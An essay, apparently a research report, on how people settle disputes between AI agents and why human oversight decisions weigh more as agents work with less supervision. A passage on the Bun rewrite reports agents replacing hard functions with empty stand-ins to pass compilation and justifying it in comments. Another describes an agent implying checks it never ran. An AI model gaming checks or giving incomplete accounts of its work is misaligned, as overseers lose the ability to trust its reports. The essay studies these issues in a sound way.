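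Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. But they observed the splits instead of assigning them, so the 3–2 cases may have been the hardest. Unanimous panels also tended to be right, which gave people a good reason to follow them.

People may misread close votes. If advisers err independently, a 3–2 vote is as strong evidence as a 2–1 vote, because each vote against cancels one in favour. With advisers who are right 70% of the time, both results multiply the odds that the majority is right by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. But people followed the 3–2 majority less often than the 2–1 majority on all three tasks. This finding is only suggestive, because different people saw the two panel sizes and the researchers did not test the difference.

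### When agreement carries no information

AIs are usually more accurate when they agree, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the higher accuracy or only to seeing the agreement. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with experience buying used cars whether an asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict as advice, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. Both partial verdicts came from the same AI, so any disagreement was within one system, not between agents.

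The researchers then picked 64 cars so that the advice was right on 75% of those where the partial verdicts agreed and 75% of those where they conflicted. Agreement therefore gave no clue about whether the advice was right. If people behaved differently when the verdicts agreed, they were responding to the agreement itself.

| | Partial verdicts hidden | Partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
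| Verdicts agree: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflict: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts conflict: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing that the verdicts agreed made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing that they conflicted had no effect. Accuracy on the cars with agreeing verdicts still rose by 3.8 percentage points, because the advice was right three times out of four. If people behaved the same way with worse advice, showing them the agreement would reduce accuracy when the advice was right less than about 58% of the time.

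Written explanations did not detectably help people reject wrong advice either, though they raised the share who followed right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Even people who saw everything were right only 66.9% of the time, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted the advice without looking at the cars.

The participants' behavior may have been reasonable. Nobody told them that agreement was uninformative in this experiment, they never learned which answers were right, and in ordinary life two sources that agree deserve more trust. The figures for rejecting wrong advice rest on only eight cars in each group. The main planned test, of whether showing partial verdicts improves overall accuracy, fell just short of statistical significance.

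Still, the same thing could easily happen with an invoice. Suppose the agent that favours paying reports that both the letter and the supplier database give the new account number. That looks like two confirmations, but if a clerk updated the database from the letter, the letter is the only source.

The finding about visible conflict is harder to generalize, because an older experiment found something different. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people judge whether film reviews were positive with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of 20. Adding a second opinion to every review made people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also took longer and were no more accurate. In a follow-up experiment, it made no difference whether the second opinion was labeled as coming from a person or from another AI, and accuracy fell in two of the four groups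 that received one.

The results may differ because Mishra and colleagues' system always gave a combined verdict after a conflict, so people could assume it had already dealt with the problem. A manager facing a deadlock gets no such verdict, so the film-review results are probably the better guide. They suggest that visible disagreement makes people warier without helping them see which side is right.

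Lu and colleagues also let some people choose whether to request a second opinion. Those who requested at least one followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful in general.

### An agent on the arbiter's side

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied disagreements between AIs in a quiz tournament. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, each chose two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16 agents. On some questions, the team first answered on its own, then saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation before giving a final answer.

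The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to believe would have scored 77.6%. When neither the team nor the AIs started with the right answer, the team still found it 5.5% of the time.

Gor and colleagues looked at 682 cases in which a team revised its answer, faced a real choice, and had at least one right answer available. Whenever a team adopted an answer that both AIs shared, it was right. This is partly because the selection excluded cases where the AIs and the team were all wrong. In the other 307 cases, the teams were right about 85% of the time. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted how each team made its choice.

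| The team chose by | Decisions (approximate) | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of the subject | 231 | 90.9% |
| The AIs' explanations | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| Stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

Choosing by confidence was hardly better than choosing at random. The paper's main text puts the success rate at 52.3%, but this figure is unreliable because it rests on only about 11 decisions. Still, there is good reason to expect poor results, because the agents came from different builders and arrived at their scores in different ways, so 93% from one and 87% from another are not comparable. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

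Teams did worst when one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one. Overall, teams failed to adopt a right answer offered by an AI in only 3.9% of 998 opportunities. In the 31 opportunities where the AIs split this way, teams failed to adopt the right answer 20 times (64.5%). Teams that had been confident failed to adopt it 17 times out of 21.

When a manager has to settle a deadlock between "pay" and "hold", one agent already supports whichever answer the manager leans towards. That support should not make the manager more confident if the agents are equally accurate and err independently. But a manager who reads the supporting agent's paragraph first may feel that it confirms their view.

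The quiz teams had a better reason to stand by an answer that an AI shared. A quiz question has thousands of possible answers, so two parties seldom give the same wrong one by chance, and keeping a shared answer was usually sensible. In 604 cases, the team was right and at least one AI agreed with it. Two parties are much more likely to make the same mistake by chance when there are only two possible answers.

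Teams also chose explanations for the wrong reasons. Whether an explanation contained quotation marks was one of the best predictors of whether a team would choose it, but a weak predictor of whether it was right. Of the features that mattered most to the teams' choices, only citing evidence from the question was also a good sign that the AI was right. In one round, one AI gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players preferred the second AI's citation, switched to its answer, and were right.

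### Two AIs arguing before a person

A disagreement can also be presented as a debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers, reply to each other over several rounds, and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

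Early results on debate were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates did not help judges who lacked full access to the text. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, and in 2024, debates between stronger models helped weaker AI judges in the same situation. In other work from 2024, where no text was hidden, debate did not consistently do better than judges answering alone.

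Two newer studies tested human judges who already had their own beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false", citing sources, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single copy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

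The single-adviser sessions directly tested whether advisers have to be right to be persuasive. Advisers who were right changed the minds of 75% of the judges who had been wrong, but advisers who were wrong, with nobody to answer them, still changed the minds of 51% of the judges who had been right. Among judges with mainstream views, a right answer turned into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate. For sceptical judges, the two formats gave similar results.

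Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments, with 507 people in five setups. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser. Starting accuracy was low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to hold a false belief about the topic.

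Debate helped, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss and is too low to justify releasing €40,000. The judges' own confidence was more informative than the quiz agents' scores. Among judges who saw a debate, with or without a later discussion, 61.3% were right. Among those who also rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% were right. Combining several judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges confer after the debate brought no further benefit.

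Carro and colleagues also found a hint that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones, though among AI judges rather than people. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. The evidence is weak because the researchers had instructed some judges to hold the false belief, which may have made them less likely to change their answers, and because the difference in panels of three could be due to chance.

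AI systems can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose the issue and prepared in advance. In a final study, the AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a children's charity.

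The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This is a reason for a department to give both agents the same short word limit. Otherwise, an agent running on a stronger model may win because its case contains more information, whether or not it is right. But nobody in this experiment was settling a dispute, so the word limit is a sensible guess that hasn't been tested.

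Debate may also become less reliable as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four methods of supervising AI. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised AI, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

The invoice dispute differs from these experiments in a more basic way, because in the experiments one side was always right and the debaters usually knew something the judge did not. The two invoice agents have read the same letter as the manager, and neither knows who wrote it. If they argued about the letterhead for three rounds, the manager would know little more than before.

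### What the agents leave out

An agent's account of a dispute can also be incomplete. Suppose the agent that answered "pay" tried to compare the signature on the letter with those on earlier letters, but could not open the earlier letters. It then writes that the letter "is consistent with the supplier's file". That is true, but a manager would probably assume that the agent had compared the signatures.

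The other agent can point out the gap only if it knows about it, and it may have run into the same missing file. The brief should take its list of failed checks from the software's log, which is a safer source because it records which files each agent tried to open and which attempts failed.

### A brief for the disputed invoice

The manager would see the brief in two steps. First the software shows the invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's file, including the letter, but not the agents' answers. The manager writes down which way they lean and what they would want to know. The software then shows the rest of the brief, including the agents' answers.

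| Element | What it contains for the invoice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The arbiter's own view | Written before the agents' answers appear | Indirect and mixed |
| The exact point in dispute | Did the supplier send the letter announcing the new account? Both agents accept the amount and the delivery. | Only reasonable |
| Evidence for each side | For: the letter has the right letterhead and order number. Against: nothing in the file shows who sent it, and the database took the new number from the letter. | Experiments favour hearing both sides; the quiz data favour citing evidence |
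| Checks that failed or never happened | Nobody has telephoned. The supplier's earlier letters would not open. | Only reasonable |
| What would settle it | A call to the number in the signed contract, which takes about two minutes | Only reasonable |
| The cost of delay | Missing the noon payment run means a €50 late fee. A wrong payment could lose €40,000. | Only reasonable |

Asking for the manager's own view first protects their independent judgment. In the studies of the hybrid confirmation tree, judges who never saw the AI's answer settled disputes more accurately than people who were given its advice. But the advised people mostly stuck to their first answer, and so did the quiz teams when an AI backed their mistake. So writing down a verdict may make it harder to abandon, which is why the first step also asks what the manager would want to know. A manager who has just written "has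 anyone called them?" has committed to a question as well as an answer. Whether this works better than asking for a verdict alone is an open question.

Naming the exact point in dispute means that people answer a question about a letter instead of choosing between two agents. Mishra and colleagues similarly recommend explaining why the parts of a system conflict instead of giving each part's case separately, and Tsuchiya and Baba suggest arranging the advisers' reasons so that people can easily compare them. Neither group tested its suggestion.

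For the invoice, the line about what would settle the dispute is probably the most valuable, although no experiment supports it, because rearranging the existing evidence can't replace the call. In the dispute over Ana's roof and Ben's air conditioning, no fact would settle the matter, so that line would be blank. The brief would instead have to say whose interests conflict and who has the authority to choose between them.

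The brief leaves out the confidence scores. A department could add them later if it found from its records that answers an agent gave with 94% confidence were right about 94% of the time. With three or more agents, the department could also include the vote, preferably noting how often such majorities had been right and whether the agents had relied on the same documents. The brief can link to the agents' full arguments for managers who want them.

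Two smaller changes take almost no effort. Software can randomly choose which side's evidence comes first, since people may favour one position on the page. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of their debaters' arguments for the same reason. The form should also allow an answer that neither agent proposed, such as paying into the old account.

A department could test the brief by sending managers half its disputes in this form and half as the agents' raw arguments, then checking later which decisions were right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, the test would need about 290 disputes in each half, which would take more than a year at ten disputes a week. Planted cases would make the test quicker, provided the managers could not tell them from real ones.

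## Why each decision matters more as agents act with less supervision

A phone call to a supplier takes a manager two minutes, whether the answer settles one invoice or redirects a month of work by dozens of agents. The more work depends on the answer, the more those two minutes are worth. The argument that each human decision will matter more as agents act with less supervision has four premises:

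1. People make fewer decisions for each unit of work that agents do.
2. Each decision commits the agents to more work.
3. The cases that still reach a person are harder.
4. The people who decide are less prepared.

When people make fewer decisions over the same 1,000 steps, each decision covers more steps on average. It doesn't necessarily have a larger effect, because a decision commits the agents only until somebody corrects it. If a manager approves a plan and then reads the agents' results every hour, a mistake in the plan may last only an hour, even if the agents work all week.

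### One decision or a hundred

Suppose a person directing agents makes N decisions, each governing S steps. If each decision is wrong with probability e, and a wrong decision wastes every step it governs, the average waste is N × S × e steps. For 1,000 total steps and a 10% error rate, that is 100 steps.

| | 100 decisions | One decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that each decision governs | 10 | 1,000 |
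| Average waste | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| Average saving from one extra point of accuracy on one decision | 0.1 step | 10 steps |
| Chance of wasting more than 200 steps | Less than 0.1% | 10% |

Raising a decision's accuracy from 90% to 91% saves 10 steps on average if the decision governs all 1,000 steps, but only 0.1 if it governs 10. The company could also save 10 steps by improving each of the 100 small decisions by a point, but if every improvement takes a two-minute phone call, that would take 200 minutes instead of two. In the escalation test, L is therefore 100 times larger for the single big decision than for a small one, while c is the same.

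The average waste is the same in both columns, so although each decision matters more, total harm doesn't rise unless something else changes. People might make worse decisions, for example because the cases are harder or they are less prepared. An error rate of 20% would double the average waste to 200 steps. The agents might also do more work in total. At the original error rate, 10,000 steps of work would waste 1,000 on average. Or one long mistake might do more harm than many short ones that waste the same number of steps. A company can usually absorb ten wasted afternoons spread over a year, but ten in a row might make it miss a product launch.

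Total harm can also fall if someone reviews the work partway through. If the reviewer looks after 50 steps and always recognises a wrong decision, the single decision wastes 5 steps on average instead of 100.

### Fewer decisions for the same work

Most of the evidence comes from people who supervise coding agents or review code, not from people who settle deadlocks. Anthropic found that the average number of human interventions in its own staff's Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If the sessions contained equal amounts of work, each intervention covered about 1.6 times as much work in December as in August.

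Customers' use changed less. The typical stretch of work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds throughout the autumn and winter. Only the very longest stretches grew much. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% rose from at most 25 minutes in early autumn to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of customers grew quickly in those months, which may have hidden a change among experienced ones.

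More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, the company's research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. Agent hours are a poor measure of work, because several agents may repeat one another's efforts. People also still intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

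In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Developers there submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it takes effect. The table compares the period before the goal with the end of the study in April 2026.

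| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. There was therefore far more code for each comment written by a person.

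He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common in the two weeks after AI-written changes. These coarse measures can miss serious incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may change more slowly.

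Open-source projects show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories, mostly from AI developers. By June 2026, the number of review comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that showed traces of AI use, and to 46% for changes that didn't. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI use, the same share as before. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the code may need fewer comments.

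### How far one decision reaches

The longer the tasks an agent can complete on its own, the more work one instruction can set off. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures task length as a time horizon, which is the time a person would need for a software task that the AI completes with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR's latest results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon is now about a human work week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

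At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, though the difficulty of the tasks may not grow as steadily. Fithian calculates that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The horizon also measures what agents can do without help, with a 50% chance of failure, and people may not leave them alone for nearly that long.

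Claude Code takes about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the user made most decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when the agent made most decisions about what to do. An AI model classified the decisions, and the study excludes runs with no user present, which may well be longer.

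A single instruction to AI agents can affect a large amount of code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, supervised up to 64 Claude agents as they translated about 535,000 lines of its code into another programming language. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing, and added more than a million lines. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

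At one stage, Sumner wanted every part of the new code to compile, which means passing the basic checks that let a program run. Some agents achieved this by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify it. Sumner added one rule telling the agents that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. Within a few hours, the agents had stopped using these workarounds.

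A wrong rule could have spread just as fast, so Sumner checked the instructions before relying on them. He spent about three hours on a translation guide and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the full run, agents began interfering with one another's saved work. Sumner was watching, so he noticed after about two minutes and banned the commands that caused it. Otherwise, the flawed instructions would have applied to all 1,448 files.

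These instructions show that one human decision can govern a great deal of agent work, but none of them settled a deadlock, so they don't show that resolving a typical deadlock affects as much. A disagreement about a file name may affect nothing else, while months of work may depend on which database a new product uses. A system could estimate how many later steps depend on a dispute before deciding how much of a person's time to request.

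### The cases that are left

Suppose a manager settles 100 disputes and is right on 95% of the 80 easy ones and 70% of the 20 hard ones, or 90% overall. Then the agents learn to settle the easy disputes themselves. The manager now gets only the hard ones, so the manager's error rate rises from 10% to 30% even though their judgment is no worse.

This could still leave the company better off. If each dispute governs 10 steps and the agents make no mistakes on the easy ones, the company wastes an average of 60 steps instead of 100. But if the 20 hard disputes now govern all 1,000 steps, or 50 each, it wastes an average of 300.

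Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial machinery. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks that nobody designed as a job for a person.

Claude Code's behaviour partly fits this description. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But many of its stops are easy for a person to handle. Anthropic found that 12% were requests for passwords or other access, and 21% were requests for test results or similar information. In the largest group, 35%, Claude Code asked the user to choose between approaches, which is the closest of the three to settling a disagreement.

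Some cases that agents cannot settle are easy for a person. The two invoice agents might argue at length about who wrote the letter, but a manager could quickly find out by calling the supplier. A case is more likely to be hard for a person who has only the evidence that the agents had. The second judges in the hybrid confirmation tree had no more evidence than the AI, and they too struggled with the cases that it got wrong.

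### Who is left to decide

Bainbridge also argued that operators lose skills they seldom use, yet need those skills most when the automation fails. Someone may watch a machine run well for months and then have to take over on the day it behaves strangely. The copilots of Air France 447 had to take over like this when their autopilot disconnected.

The experimental evidence on AI is more about failing to learn skills than about losing them. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which people who wrote essays with an LLM remembered less of what they had written. Neither study tested experienced people before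 and after years of relying on agents, which would be better evidence of skill loss.

So far, the evidence that experts are losing skill is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months. Bodkin and colleagues quote another, who described days when everything broke and they no longer knew what they had been working on. This can happen even to programmers who have lost no skill, because they may know little about code that agents wrote last week. Anthropic's developers now produce about eight times as much code as they did before coding agents, although the company says this overstates the gain in productivity.

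An arbiter who never learned a subject may do about half as well as one who did, while an expert who has become rusty may lose little. Anthropic rated each Claude Code user's knowledge of the task at hand and looked for firm evidence of success, such as passing tests. Novices succeeded by this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for intermediate to expert users. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because both ratings came from the same transcripts and users may look more knowledgeable when a session goes well.

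People may also get better at supervising agents with practice. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in, or they may give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often.

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to find out whether people still understand what their agents produce. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and, with little notice, ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company pauses any release that depends on it. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Nobody has yet tried this at a leading AI company. An accounts department could do something similar by asking a manager to explain last month's ruling on scratched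 chairs.

### The price of careful checking

Even a well-prepared person may have little reason to check carefully. Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at the Wharton School, argues that as AI improves, companies have to pay workers more to get careful checks. When AI is nearly always right, workers can see that a careful check will probably find nothing, so they put in less effort without the extra pay. Wharton Human AI Research summarises his argument in *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*.

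A simple calculation shows why the price rises. Suppose a careful check costs a manager effort worth €10 and catches every error, and the company pays a bonus, b, whenever no error comes to light. If a share e of the AI's answers are wrong, a manager who checks gains b − €10, while one who approves everything gains (1 − e) × b on average. Checking is worth the effort only if

b > €10 ÷ e.

The bonus has to exceed €100 if 10% of answers contain errors, and €1,000 if 1% do. The company pays it on every case that the manager checks.

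The company could instead pay only for errors that the manager finds. The bonus would still have to exceed €1,000, but the company would pay it on only one case in 100, or about €10 per case. It would then have to confirm each reported error, because managers would have a reason to report correct answers as wrong. The company could also plant errors in another 5% of the cases. The manager would then find an error in about 6% of them, and the bonus for a clean record would fall to about €170.

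This problem is smaller at a deadlock than in routine checking. When one agent answers "pay" and the other "hold", the manager knows that one of them is wrong. If each is equally likely to be right, the bonus has to exceed €20 to make checking worthwhile. But if the manager learns that one agent is right in 95% of disputes, siding with it becomes the easy choice, and the bonus has to exceed €200. Cachon also suggests making inspection quicker. Halving the effort of a check would halve the bonus needed in each case.

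### Objections

Agents may come to settle disputes better than people do, in which case the model supports leaving people out. Replacing an agent that is right 95% of the time with a person who is right 90% of the time wastes, on average, an extra half step when the decision governs 10 steps and an extra 50 steps when it governs 1,000. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which those who had help from an AI did no better on average than those who didn't, although the AI alone outperformed about three quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight. They also treated it as separate evidence, although it often rested on the same information as their own judgment.

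Current agents are weaker at judgment than at tasks whose answers software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six leading models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. These tests did not involve settling a dispute, and the results may soon be out of date. But even if agents' judgment improves, some disputes will still be about authority. The operations director chooses between the roof and the air conditioning because the company gave the director that responsibility, and a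 more accurate agent would not automatically acquire it.

Deadlocks may also become rare. In the Bun rewrite, two agents reviewed each piece of work and another applied their corrections, so most disagreements over the code never reached Sumner. If 100 disputes become 10 because agents correctly settle the other 90, and each remaining dispute still affects 10 steps, the average waste from human error falls from 100 steps to 10, but no single decision matters more than before. Rarer decisions matter more only if more work depends on each one, or if the arbiter gets too little practice. It is also a bad sign if disputes disappear because the agents have started making the same mistakes.

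People can undo most of what agents do, but the more actions agents take, the more likely it is that at least one is irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one is about 8% in 10 actions, 55% in 100, and more than 99.9% in 1,000. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long runs will contain none. A company can avoid much of this risk by having agents ask a person before any irreversible step. But somebody still has to notice a reversible mistake before undoing it, and the time the agents spent on it is lost.

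The hardest objection to answer is that errors the agents share may do more harm than badly settled disputes. In the earlier example of two agents with correlated errors and an arbiter who is right in 75% of their disputes, the arbiter decides 4.8% of all cases wrongly, while the agents agree on a wrong answer in 10.4%. Longer runs also increase the harm from shared errors, because a shared error can affect 1,000 steps as easily as a wrong decision can, and no dispute alerts anyone to it.

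This objection is largely right about total harm, at least when agents are as similar as these. The Bun rewrite introduced 19 known faults that got past both the agents' reviews and a test suite with more than a million checks. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Sumner's team has fixed all 19. A better decision at a deadlock would not have prevented a fault that no agent had questioned.
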